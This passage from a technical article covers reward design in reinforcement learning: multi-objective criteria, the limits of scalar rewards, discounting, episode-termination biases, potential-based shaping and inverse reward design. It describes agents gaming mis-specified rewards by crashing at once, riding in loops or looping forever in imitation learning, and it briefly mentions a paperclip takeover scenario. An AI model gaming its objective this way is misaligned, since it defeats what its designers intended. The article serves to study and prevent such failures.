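The other is to take the utility of each episode's return first and then average the utilities, known as expected scalarised returns (ESR):

ESR: E[ u( Σ γᵗ rₜ ) ]

Under SER, the coin flip scores the smaller of its two averages. Both are 5.5, so its score is higher than B's 5. Under ESR, it scores 1 every day, so its average is 1, below B's 5.

| Utility function | A | B | C | Coin flip between A and C | Best of the four |
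|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 11 | 10 | 11 | 11 | Tie of A, C and coin flip |
| Sum, South counted in pairs | 10.5 | 7.5 | 6 | 8.25 | A |
| Minimum, by SER | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5.5 | Coin flip |
| Minimum, by ESR | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | B |
| Minimum, by SER, South counted in parcels | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5.5 | A |

SER and ESR are always equivalent when the utility function is a weighted sum. For other utility functions, the right criterion depends on how people experience the outcomes. Hayes and colleagues describe a commuter whose employer is flexible about starting times. SER fits this case because early days make up for late ones. If the employer fines every late arrival, ESR fits because each journey has to succeed by itself. ESR is also needed for a patient who will have a treatment only once.

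Choosing the wrong one of the two tends to overstate the policy's value. If the utility function is concave, meaning that each extra unit adds no more than the one before, the SER score is never below the ESR score. The minimum is one such function. A company that reported the coin flip's SER score of 5.5 to clients who need deliveries every day would overstate the service more than fivefold.

In 2021 Hayes and colleagues wrote that multi-objective reinforcement learning most commonly used SER and had badly understudied ESR, while game theory usually used ESR. A designer who adopts a published method without checking which criterion it optimises may therefore be optimising the utility of average returns only because that is the convention.

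Episode length also matters. Suppose the company judges its service over two-day episodes and follows a fixed timetable, running A on one day and C on the next. Each client gets 11 deliveries per episode, compared with 10 under B, so the timetable is better even under ESR. A client who can store goods overnight might agree with that result, but one who sells fresh fish would not.

Designers must also decide whether to allow random policies. Under a non-linear utility function, a random policy can be strictly better than every deterministic one, as the coin flip is under SER. Deschamps and colleagues point out that some randomness can help a fleet of cars by keeping them from all taking the same road. But patients would probably object to a doctor who chose their medicine at random, and Hayes and colleagues reject any reservoir policy that might open the dam gates and flood a town, however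 good its other outcomes.

### What one reward function can express

A company might try to avoid all this by replacing the utility function with one ordinary reward under which balanced service scores best. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, worked out when that is possible. They call a multi-objective task expressible if some scalar reward that depends only on the current state and action ranks all policies in the same order as the designer's rule for combining the objectives.

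They prove that a scalar reward of this kind can produce the ranking only if a weighted sum of the separate rewards, R = w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ, also produces it.

Like the earlier proof about unhackable proxies, this one relies on every return being a weighted sum of a policy's visit counts. Suppose a scalar reward reproduces the designer's ranking, and take two policies with equal returns on every objective. The rule ranks them equally, so the scalar reward must give them equal returns too. Because visit counts can shift a little in every direction open to them, Skalse and Abate can extend this from actual policies to the whole space around them, so any shift that leaves every objective's return unchanged also leaves the scalar return unchanged. By a standard result in linear algebra, the scalar return is then a weighted sum of the objectives' returns, plus a constant that does not affect the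 ranking.

For the delivery company, no reward can reproduce the ranking that SER produces with the minimum. SER scores A and C at 1 and a coin flip between them at 5.5, so it ranks the coin flip above both. Under any reward, the expected return of the coin flip lies halfway between the expected returns of A and C, so it cannot be higher than both.

The theorem also excludes other sensible instructions, apart from degenerate cases. The company cannot use a scalar reward to express "serve South as well as possible, and consider North only to break ties", "satisfy as many clients as possible, where four deliveries satisfy a client", or "maximise North's deliveries once South has five". A scalar reward can express the minimum if one client never receives more than the other under any policy, because the minimum is then that client's total.

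This result is about the ranking of all policies. If the company cares only about which policy comes first, a scalar reward can be enough. Skalse and Abate show that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some scalar reward makes that policy optimal. If B is a fixed timetable of this kind, the company can reward the van for every turn that follows it. But someone has to discover B before they can write that reward, and the reward will rank imperfect timetables by how many turns they share with B, regardless of the service clients receive. Skalse and Abate care about the whole ranking because training in a complex environment seldom finds the optimal policy, so the order of the other policies affects what the agent ends up doing.

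Another shortcut is to apply the utility function to the reward at each step. Each delivery earns (1, 0) or (0, 1), so under the minimum every policy scores 0 and the agent learns nothing. This error is harder to notice with a sum of square roots. Applied to the day's totals, the sum gives A and C √10 + √1 = 4.16 and B √5 + √5 = 4.47, so B wins. Applied to each delivery, it gives √1 + √0 = 1 every time. A, B and C then score 11, 10 and 11, which no longer reflects the designer's concern for balance, and no error message appears.

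Skalse and Abate prove a related limit on expressing risk aversion through rewards. Many people would rather have 900,000 dollars for certain than an even chance of two million, although the gamble is worth more on average. Economists model this preference with a concave function of the payoff, such as its logarithm. In reinforcement learning, the payoff is the return. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, a designer cannot change the rewards so that the new return is the logarithm of the old one for every conceivable sequence of states and actions. Two reward functions that rank all such sequences alike have returns that differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor, so switching between them does not change the agent's attitude to risk.

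In some environments, a reward on the final state can be any function of the return. This is true, for example, if the agent can reach each state by only one route, because the state then reveals everything that happened earlier. However, the designer would need to know the environment in detail, and the reward might lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

### Is scalar reward enough?

These results bear on a wider dispute about artificial intelligence. In *Reward is Enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object to the assumption that this reward can be a single number. They quote the original paper as claiming that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse utilities and weighted combinations of objectives.

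The claim about weighted combinations is correct. The claim about risk-averse utilities conflicts with Skalse and Abate's theorem, at least for rewards that depend only on the current step and must work in any environment. A defender of scalar reward can answer that the state may include a record of the past. Suppose the van's state includes the day's two running totals, and its only reward comes at closing time and equals the smaller total. A then earns 1, B earns 5, C earns 1 and the coin flip earns 1, which matches the ranking by ESR.

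This answer does not work for SER. Even if the reward depends on the whole day's history, the coin flip's expected return is halfway between those of A and C, so no daily reward can make the coin flip better than both. The company could avoid this only by making each episode cover many days. A scalar reward with enough memory can therefore represent concern for each episode's outcome, but not a preference for mixing policies to improve the average.

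Vamplew and colleagues also argue that keeping objectives separate makes an agent more flexible. If North's contract ends, an agent that learned about each client separately can adjust almost at once, but one that has only observed the sum of North's and South's deliveries has no basis for changing its behaviour. This is a good reason to keep the objectives separate during training, even when the current utility function is a plain sum.

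Vamplew and colleagues' argument from biology is less decisive. Animals have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, which work on different time scales and depend on the state of the body. Yet evolution produced these drives while selecting for reproductive success alone. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an artificial agent might likewise develop several internal rewards while maximising a single external one, but they argue that building the objectives in explicitly is more practical. This is a claim about engineering, so it does not refute Silver and colleagues' hypothesis in principle.

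In *Reward is Enough*, Silver and colleagues suggest that an agent rewarded for each round pebble it collects might learn to use tools, persuade people to help and even build a corporation. Discussing safety, Vamplew and colleagues compare this example to a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity to make paperclips. A vector of rewards would help only if it included the things that the pebble collector might damage. Once a designer has fixed the utility function, an agent with a vector of rewards is also maximising a single number. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a multi-objective design would not guarantee control of a superhuman system, though they expect it to be more transparent.

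### When the utility function is right but hard to use

Even if the company chooses a concave utility function, training can go wrong in a way that does not arise with a weighted sum. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2026) analyses this problem for policy-gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that increases its utility.

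By the chain rule of calculus, that direction is

∇u(V) = (∂u/∂V₁) ∇V₁ + (∂u/∂V₂) ∇V₂ + …

Each slope ∂u/∂Vᵢ is the current value of one more unit of objective i, and it acts as a temporary weight. With a weighted sum, the slopes are constants the designer chose. With a curved utility function, they depend on the policy's true average returns, which the agent has to estimate from a batch of trial episodes. Even if the estimated returns are unbiased, the slopes calculated from them are generally biased.

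For example, suppose the utility is the logarithm of North's average plus the logarithm of South's, so the slope for each client is 1 divided by its average. Under the current policy, North gets five or six deliveries a day with equal chance, and South gets one or ten. Both clients average 5.5, so both slopes should be 1/5.5, or 0.18. If the agent estimates the averages from a single day, North's slope is 1/5 or 1/6, which averages 0.18, and South's is 1/1 or 1/10, which averages 0.55. Training therefore gives a delivery to South three times the weight of one to North, only because South's deliveries vary more, although the two are equally valuable under the designer's utility function at this point.

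Larger batches reduce the error. In this example, South's average slope falls to 0.37 with two days per estimate, 0.25 with four and about 0.183 with a hundred. But the agent has to collect a new batch each time it updates its policy. Ganesh and Aggarwal say this is why, in earlier analyses, the agent needed a number of samples proportional to 1/ε⁴ to come within ε of the best utility, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning needs only 1/ε² (ignoring logarithmic factors). To make ε ten times smaller, the agent would need 10,000 times as many samples instead of 100 times as many.

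Two remedies provably restore the better rate. The first estimates the slopes from batches of random size. Most batches are small, and the occasional large ones add a correction scaled up to offset their rarity, so the average estimate equals that of a very large batch with a fraction of the samples. The second applies when the utility function is smooth enough that the largest part of the error cancels, so a standard method with moderate batches is sufficient.

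Neither proof covers the strict minimum, because both require slopes that change gradually. The minimum's slope is 1 for whichever client is behind and 0 for the other, so it jumps when the other client falls behind instead. A designer who wants the guarantee has to replace the minimum with a smoothed version and decide how much smoothing is acceptable.

In the terms used earlier, this is a statistical bias in an estimate, and the specification itself may be correct. A designer can avoid the bias completely by choosing a weighted sum, which creates an incentive to choose one even where it does not fit.

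An agent with a non-linear utility function often still needs rewards after it has stopped learning, because its best action can depend on the rewards it has already received (Vamplew and Foale, 2026, *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*). Its owner must then keep the equipment that measures rewards, which the owner of an ordinary agent could remove after training.

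Their example works for the delivery company with little change. In the morning, the van makes four deliveries to either North or South, chosen at random. In the afternoon, the van chooses which client gets four more. If that choice can depend on who was served in the morning, the van serves the other client, and the day ends at (4, 4) with a minimum of 4. If it can't, the van chooses the wrong client half the time. Those days end at (8, 0) or (0, 8) with a minimum of 0, so the minimum averages 2 over all days.

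The usual solution is to add the rewards received so far to the agent's description of its situation, which is then called an augmented state. A van can easily keep count of its deliveries, but other agents need extra equipment to track their rewards. Vamplew and Foale cite robots that learn to fold clothes or handle liquids with the help of thermal cameras, motion-capture sensors and accelerometers, which the designers need only to calculate rewards. Once trained, an ordinary robot can work without this equipment, but one with an augmented state would still need it and would stop working properly if a sensor failed.

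A designer could train a reward model to predict the rewards from the robot's observations. Vamplew and Foale show that substituting these predictions for the real rewards only after training can lead to poor decisions. In the delivery example, a model without access to the morning's deliveries predicts their average, (2, 2), every day. That situation never occurred in training, and the van's afternoon choice is again wrong half the time. Suppose the van could instead choose a quieter route that always ends the day at (3, 3). The original route is better with real rewards, scoring 4 against 3, but it scores only 2 with predicted rewards, so the quieter route is then better. If real rewards will be unavailable after training, Vamplew and Foale advise using the reward model during training too, so that the agent learns the policy that suits the information it will have.

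Some tasks don't have this problem. In a fully deterministic environment, an agent following a fixed policy always reaches a given situation having collected the same rewards, and in some tasks all the rewards arrive at the end. Video games and online trading systems calculate rewards as part of their normal operation. The problem is greatest for physical machines whose objectives are hard to measure.

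### Learning several policies instead

Hayes and colleagues recommend a single-policy method when the designer knows the utility function and it is unlikely to change. Otherwise, they recommend learning a set of policies and letting the decision makers choose among them. Work on wet clutches, which are used in some vehicle transmissions, shows that a designer may miss better policies without such a set. One team combined the aims of engaging the clutch quickly and smoothly in a single reward and got acceptable results. A later team compared the policies produced by several utility functions and found some better than the first team's.

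The delivery company may or may not see policy B, depending on which set of policies a multi-policy method computes. A coverage set for a class of utility functions contains at least one best policy for every function in the class. In symbols, for every u in the class, the set contains a policy π such that u(V(π)) ≥ u(V(π′)) for every possible policy π′. If the class contains only weighted sums, the set is called a convex coverage set, and here it consists of A and C. If the class contains every utility function that increases when any objective improves, and the company rules out random policies, the set is a Pareto coverage set and includes B.

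Deschamps and colleagues warn that some papers use "Pareto front" and "convex coverage set" interchangeably, although the methods in those papers can recover only a convex coverage set. A manager who buys such a system might think A and C are the only options. If random mixtures are acceptable and only averages matter, mixtures of policies in the convex coverage set can match or beat everything on the Pareto front, as the coin flip beats B. But those mixtures don't help clients who need deliveries every day, so returning only A and C therefore settles the choice between SER and ESR before the manager sees the options.

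Researchers disagree about how much extra computation the set requires. Deschamps and colleagues say multi-policy methods need more computation but are more flexible. Vamplew and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on utility-based learning, argue that the extra computation can be fairly small, because one neural network can take the utility function's parameters as input and reuse each experience to improve many policies at once. Their argument is persuasive for a utility function with one or two adjustable parameters, but less so when there are many objectives. A designer who tried every combination of weights in steps of 0.1 would need 11 combinations for two objectives, 66 for three, 1,001 for five and 92,378 for ten. Hayes and colleagues mention a study that lists about seventeen objectives for buying a single tank, and that many objectives would require more than five million combinations.

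Good methods avoid most of this work, because many combinations of weights share the same best policy. In the delivery example, all eleven lead to A or C. The number of policies worth showing is harder to reduce. Barring exact ties, adding an objective never removes a policy from the Pareto front, and it often adds some. Hayes and colleagues warn that solution sets can become too large to compute, in which case designers have to ask for more information about preferences. People can easily compare three delivery plans, but with thousands they need software that questions them and models their preferences, which brings back the problem of getting the utility function right.

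A larger set of policies also doesn't help with objectives that the designer left out. Hayes and colleagues imagine an agent that controls traffic in part of a city, with total pollution as one objective. Each policy is presented with its pollution total, but a map of the results shows high pollution around a school. The remedy is to split the objective in two, one for the whole area and one for sensitive places such as schools, and then learn new policies.

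Someone still has to choose a policy. If a local council picks the policy for a reservoir after seeing the possible trade-offs, as Hayes and colleagues suggest, the choice is visible, and the council can switch to another policy without new training if its priorities change. But this doesn't ensure that everyone affected has a say. If the delivery company leaves the decision to the manager of North's account, who earns a bonus on North's deliveries, the manager will probably choose policy A even though B is also available.

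## How do step-by-step rewards, discounting and episode endings go wrong?

The delivery company could compare its policies by daily totals because every day had the same length and the order of deliveries didn't matter. But most agents receive rewards at many points within an episode, and their actions affect how long the episode lasts. Even with a single objective, a designer has to decide how much a delayed reward counts, what happens to the score once an episode ends, and whether to reward signs of progress.

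### One discount factor at different speeds

At the common default discount factor of 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one. Those 69 steps last about seven seconds for a car that makes ten decisions a second, and 69 days for a system that adjusts a patient's medicine once a day.

| Discount factor | Steps until a reward counts half | At ten decisions a second | At one decision a day |
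|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 0.7 seconds | 6.6 days |
| 0.99 | 69 | 7 seconds | 69 days |
| 0.999 | 693 | 69 seconds | 1.9 years |

If an engineer copies the discount factor of 0.99 from the medical system to the car, future outcomes will not keep the same priority. In the car, a collision one minute ahead is 600 steps away and has a weight of 0.0024, so a collision penalty of 1,000 counts as 2.4 now.

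Making decisions more often can also change the best policy if the discount factor stays at 0.99 per step. Suppose slowing down gives the car a reward of −1 now and 2 five seconds later. At ten decisions a second, the later reward is 50 steps away and worth 2 × 0.605 = 1.21, so the car should slow down. At twenty decisions a second, it is 100 steps away and worth 0.73, so the car should not slow down, even though the engineer's preferences haven't changed. To keep the original balance between immediate and later rewards, the engineer has to replace 0.99 with its square root, about 0.995, and halve any reward that the agent earns at every step.

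The discount factor γ also determines how much a continuing reward is worth relative to a single one. A reward of 1 at every step, forever, is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99 and 1,000 when γ is 0.999. If a robot can either earn 1 per step indefinitely or finish its job for a single reward of 150, it should finish when γ is 0.99 but continue when γ is 0.999.

### When ending the episode scores best

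Suppose a car loses 1 point for every step on the road, to encourage speed. Its destination is 50 steps away, and a crash incurs a penalty of 20 and ends the episode. Driving to the destination scores −50. Crashing on the first step scores −1 − 20 = −21, so the best policy is to crash immediately. This happens because the agent implicitly receives zero for every step after the episode ends, a reward the designer never wrote down and one that is better than −1.

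A larger crash penalty helps, but the size needed depends on the length of the trip. It must exceed 49 for this destination and 99 for one 100 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.99, the step penalties add up to only 100 even on an endless trip, so a crash penalty of 99 is enough at any distance. A crash penalty chosen this way depends on the step penalty and the discount factor, not on how bad a crash is.

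A positive reward for every step can lead an agent to prolong the episode. If the car earns 1 for every step it stays safely on the road and 20 for arriving, driving straight to the destination in 50 steps scores 70, while circling the block for 200 steps scores 200. Adding a constant to every reward is harmless when all episodes have the same length, because it changes every policy's return equally. When the agent can influence the length, a positive constant gives it an incentive to prolong the episode, and a negative constant gives it an incentive to end the episode early.

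Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found such constants hidden in algorithms whose users write no reward. In adversarial imitation learning, a network called the discriminator learns to tell an expert's actions from the agent's. It outputs D, an estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert, and the agent earns more for a higher D. One common reward formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, and another, log D, is never positive. With either formula, the reward after an episode ends is zero, so the first favours long episodes (survival bias) and the second favours short ones (termination bias).

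In their example, the expert walks from place 1 to place 2 and then to the goal. The agent walks from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of both the expert's and the agent's steps, so an ideal discriminator gives it D = 1/2. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the agent's, so its D is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3. The expert never takes the step back from 2 to 1, so that step gets D = 0.

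With the positive formula and logarithms to base 10, these steps earn 0.301, 0.477 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route scores 0.301 + 0.99 × 0.477 = 0.77. The agent's detour scores 0.301 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.301 + 0.97 × 0.477 = 1.06. An algorithm meant to imitate the expert therefore gives a higher score to walking in a circle than to the expert's own route.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) shows that even a perfect discriminator can reward an agent for never finishing its task. If the discriminator gives a fixed reward for every expert action and nothing for any other, an agent can follow the expert until one step before the goal, then alternate between wrong and right actions for ever. This earns at least as much as finishing whenever γ ≥ 1 − γ², which is true when the discount factor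 γ is about 0.618 or higher. At γ = 0.99, the loop earns almost 50 times as much as the final step.

The negative formula can appear to work because finishing quickly is the right behavior in many test tasks. When Jena and colleagues fixed D at 0.5, the reward contained no information about the expert, but agents still learned to complete the simpler tasks. *DERAIL* (2020), a suite of small diagnostic tasks, includes a pair that can reveal this problem. In both tasks, the agent can move between two states until time runs out or end the episode early. Every step earns +1 in the first task and −1 in the second, so an algorithm that always ends early does well only on the second.

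Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to treat the end of an episode as a state the agent stays in forever, and to let the discriminator learn a reward for that state. At a discount factor of 0.99, staying there is worth 99 times the state's reward per step. Jena and colleagues object that such a large sum can outweigh everything else when an episode can end in several ways. In one of their tasks, the agent should open a red door and then a blue one, but the episode ends when the blue door opens, whether or not the red one is open. If the ended state earns 0.3 per step, opening the blue door is worth 29.7 either way. In Jena and colleagues' experiments, agents with this remedy settled on worse policies in tasks of this kind, but the experiments used their own variant of the algorithm and averaged over only three training runs.

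They propose the formula log D − log(1 − D), which is positive for expert-like actions and negative for others. With a perfect discriminator, neither looping nor quitting early then earns more than copying the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues had already examined this formula in an earlier algorithm and found that it biases agents towards ending episodes at the start of training. At that stage, the discriminator can easily tell the agent's actions from the expert's, so almost every action earns a negative reward and the agent learns to end the episode. The two findings are compatible because the proof assumes an agent that can already copy the expert, while the early bias affects an agent that can't yet.

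A designer who writes rewards by hand can avoid many of these problems by listing every way an episode can end and assigning each one a value. For the car, the designer would decide how much worse a crash is than a late arrival, then check that the total rewards reflect this on the longest trip as well as a typical one.

### Bonuses for progress

An agent learns slowly if it receives a reward only at the end, so designers add shaping rewards, which are meant to guide learning rather than measure the outcome. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) cites their work as an early case in which shaping changed the best policy unpredictably and for the worse.

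A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a kind of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

To see why this is safe, add up the discounted bonuses over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

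[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it, the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it, and so on. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the potential is zero when the episode ends, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

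Suppose a robot starts five steps from a goal, receives a reward of 10 on arrival and has a discount factor of 0.99. It can walk straight to the goal or move back and forth forever between its starting square and the next one.

| Extra reward | Walk to the goal | Shuttle for ever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.61 | 0 |
| +1 for each step closer | 14.51 | 50.25 |
| +1 for each step closer, −1 for each step away | 14.51 | 0.50 |
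| Potential equal to minus the distance | 14.61 | 5.00 |

The simple bonus makes shuttling the best policy. Penalizing steps away from the goal removes the incentive to shuttle in this example, but it still distorts the comparison by increasing the lead of walking to the goal from 9.61 to about 14.0. The bonuses add 4.90 to the return from walking but, after the penalties, only 0.50 to the return from shuttling. The potential adds exactly 5 to both returns, so the lead remains 9.61.

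The guarantee holds only if the shaping formula uses the agent's own discount factor and the potential depends only on the state. If an episode can last forever, the discount factor must also be below 1 and the potential must be bounded, so that the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. If the episode ends, the potential of the final state must be zero.

That last condition is easy to miss. Suppose we raise the crash penalty to 60 for the car that loses 1 per step, and ignore discounting. Arriving now scores −50 and crashing immediately scores −61, so arriving is better. An engineer then adds the battery charge as a potential to teach the car to save energy. The charge starts at 50 and falls by 1 per step. An immediate crash leaves a charge of 49, so its bonuses add up to 49 − 50 = −1, for a total of −62. Arriving uses up the battery, so its bonuses add up to −50, for a total of −100, and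 crashing is the best policy again. If the engineer sets the potential to zero at the end of every episode, both policies lose 50 and arriving still scores 11 more than crashing.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: a designer who knows nothing about the environment can rely only on potential-based shaping, because any other bonus changes the best policy in some environment. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition that, without discounting, the bonuses around any closed loop must add up to zero, or the agent can gain reward by going round it. The lactate term in the sepsis reward described earlier fails this test, since a sudden rise followed by a gradual fall gives the agent a net positive bonus.

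However, an ad hoc bonus is not always harmful. A designer who knows the environment has more freedom, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the best policies. For example, lowering the reward for an action that no good policy takes does no damage. But using this freedom requires knowing which policies are good, and shaping is most useful when nobody knows that yet. A badly scaled potential can slow training, even though it leaves the ranking of policies intact.

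### What experts do by trial and error

Most designers adjust the reward values until training seems to work. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. An earlier survey by Knox and colleagues found the same approach in every publication on autonomous driving that they examined.

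Booth and colleagues studied the consequences in a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty. The agent moves on a grid with food in one corner, water in another and some walls. An episode lasts 200 steps. At each step the agent moves, eats or drinks, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. It can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and it becomes hungry again on any step when it does not eat. The true score is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

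A reward function in this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The simplest choice gives 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise, which matches the true score. Booth and colleagues let each number take one of nine values between −1 and 1 and removed the reward functions that obviously favour standing at the water and drinking, which left 5,196. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of every action in every state, and added up the true score over all 2,000 training episodes.

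They then changed one setting at a time and ranked the reward functions again. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, 0.04 between 0.99 and 0.5, and 0.12 between 0.8 and 0.5. It was 0.11 between two learning rates, which control how much each new experience changes the agent's estimates. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.07 means that the two rankings put about 54 of every 100 pairs of reward functions in the same order, compared with 50 expected by chance.

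One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 further trials, the agent's average score, out of a possible 400,000, was between 5,000 and 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99 and between 87,000 and 102,000 with 0.8. A designer who tuned the discount factor by watching training would have chosen 0.8, which discounts food nine steps away to 13% of its value.

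Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks, on 107 reward functions written by people. Five of the six correlations between pairs of algorithms lay between −0.08 and 0.13. The sixth, between the closely related PPO and A2C, was 0.25, and the plain reward did best with both. Another reward function scored 232,055 out of a million with one algorithm and 107 with another.

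These scores cover the whole of training, so they mix the quality of the final policy with the speed of learning. A reward function can rank low because its best policy is bad or because the agent did not find that policy in time. Only the first is specification bias, but the second still matters for research because a reward tuned to one algorithm makes other algorithms look worse. If researchers remove a component from an algorithm and the score drops, the component may have been useful, or the reward may have been tuned with that component in place.

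Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, design rewards for this world. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings while thinking aloud, and those who finished in the top ten earned a $10 bonus. The first 12 struggled with a 6×6 grid, so the other 18 used a 4×4 grid.

The researchers then calculated the best policy under each submitted reward and compared its true score with that of the best policy under the plain reward. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submissions passed. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% passed. The rest failed to encode the task, and no learning algorithm could fix that because even the best policies under those rewards were wrong. The participants knew that the positions would vary, but each agent they trained saw only one layout.

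One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and gave it a reward of 1. Being only hungry got 0.3, being only thirsty got −0.35, and being both got −1. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely, even though the ranking sounds sensible. Suppose that food and water are nine steps apart. On a lucky trip, the agent walks to the food without becoming thirsty and earns 2.7, eats for about ten steps and earns 10, then walks back hungry and thirsty and loses 9. The trip averages 0.13 per step (3.7 over 28 steps), whereas staying at the water earns 0.3 on every step when the agent is not thirsty. Yet only the trip adds to the true score, by ten points.

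Booth and colleagues trace such mistakes to a mismatch between how people choose rewards and how algorithms use them. Of the experts, 83% set rewards by judging how good each situation was in itself, but an agent adds up rewards over time. A small positive reward for a state where the agent can remain is therefore worth more than a large one that it can collect only briefly. Only 30% of the experts mentioned accumulation. 97% also shaped their rewards, which was unnecessary because every available algorithm could learn from the plain reward.

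Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of experts (15 of 22) overfitted their reward to their choice of algorithm or settings. The 22 were those who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layout. The researchers retrained agents on every function each person had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted a person as overfitting if, with any of the three, an earlier function beat the submitted one by 20,000 points (2% of the maximum score, or four steps per episode). The results show that the final choices transferred badly to other algorithms. One expert, for example, tried a function that scored 138,092 with a standard algorithm and submitted another that scored 1,031. But the results don't show that the experts had fitted their choices closely to their own algorithms, because someone who tried four functions and kept one at random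 would often meet the criterion too.

The 53% figure is stronger evidence because it does not depend on any training run. But it comes from one artificial task, an hour's work and mostly student participants. Engineers with months to test a reward would find some of these mistakes, but their tasks would involve far more than four numbers and have no known true score to check against.

Booth and colleagues recommend that designers define two rewards, one to specify the task and one to help the agent learn. The second can be as ad hoc as training requires, as long as the designers judge the finished policy by the first. Booth and colleagues recommend the same separation for the discount factor.

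### Reading a written reward as evidence

Another response is to accept that designers make mistakes and to build agents that allow for them. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that a designer tests a reward in some training environment and tends to choose one that produces good behaviour there. If w is the list of true weights and w̃ the list that the designer wrote, they model the choice as

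P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × average true return of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training),

where β expresses how skilled the designer is. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives a probability for each possible w. Weights that would have led to equally good behaviour in training remain equally plausible, even if the designer wrote down only one of them.

"Inverse Reward Design" tests a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The training map contains dirt and grass, and the designer forgets about lava, which covers 5% of the test map. A robot that optimises the reward as written may drive through the lava. With inverse reward design, the robot can infer that the weight on lava is unknown, because no lava weight would have changed its behaviour in training.

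Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose that a short cut across lava saves four steps, each with a reward of −1, and that weights of −10, 0 and 10 on the lava are equally plausible. The average weight is 0, so a robot that maximises the average return takes the short cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot plan for the worst plausible weights, under which the short cut loses 10 points and the detour only 4. In their simulations, these robots entered lava less often than robots that optimised the reward as specified. This was still true when the robots had to recognise terrain from raw sensor data, although every method did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

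Planning for the worst case would also make the robot avoid a pot of gold that the designer never mentioned, because the gold would have the same three plausible weights as the lava. The designer also has to choose a reference point that counts as zero, because adding a constant to a feature can change which action looks best in the worst case. This doesn't affect a robot that maximises the average reward across the plausible weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results when they compared each option with the robot's typical experience in training, and they expect the right reference point to depend on the situation.

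The experiment with Hungry Thirsty supports part of the premise. Many of the experts' rewards worked in the easy layout and failed in the hard one, as one would expect if a reward is reliable only where its designer tested it. But 17% failed in the easy layout too, and the method would draw wrong conclusions from those. The method also assumes that designers make random errors, but judging situations one at a time is a systematic error, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave systematic errors to future work.

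Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, use the same inference to make reward design easier. When a designer tunes one reward for many environments, a change that fixes the behaviour in one often breaks it in another. In their method, the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the algorithm infers the true weights that best explain all these rewards.

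Averaging the separate rewards would not work. Suppose one map has grass but no rocks, and the designer gives grass a weight of −2 and leaves rocks at 0. On a second map with rocks but no grass, the designer gives rocks −5 and leaves grass at 0. The averages are −1 for grass and −2.5 for rocks, half of what the designer wanted. The zeros have little influence on the inference, however, because they had no effect on behaviour in the maps where the designer wrote them.

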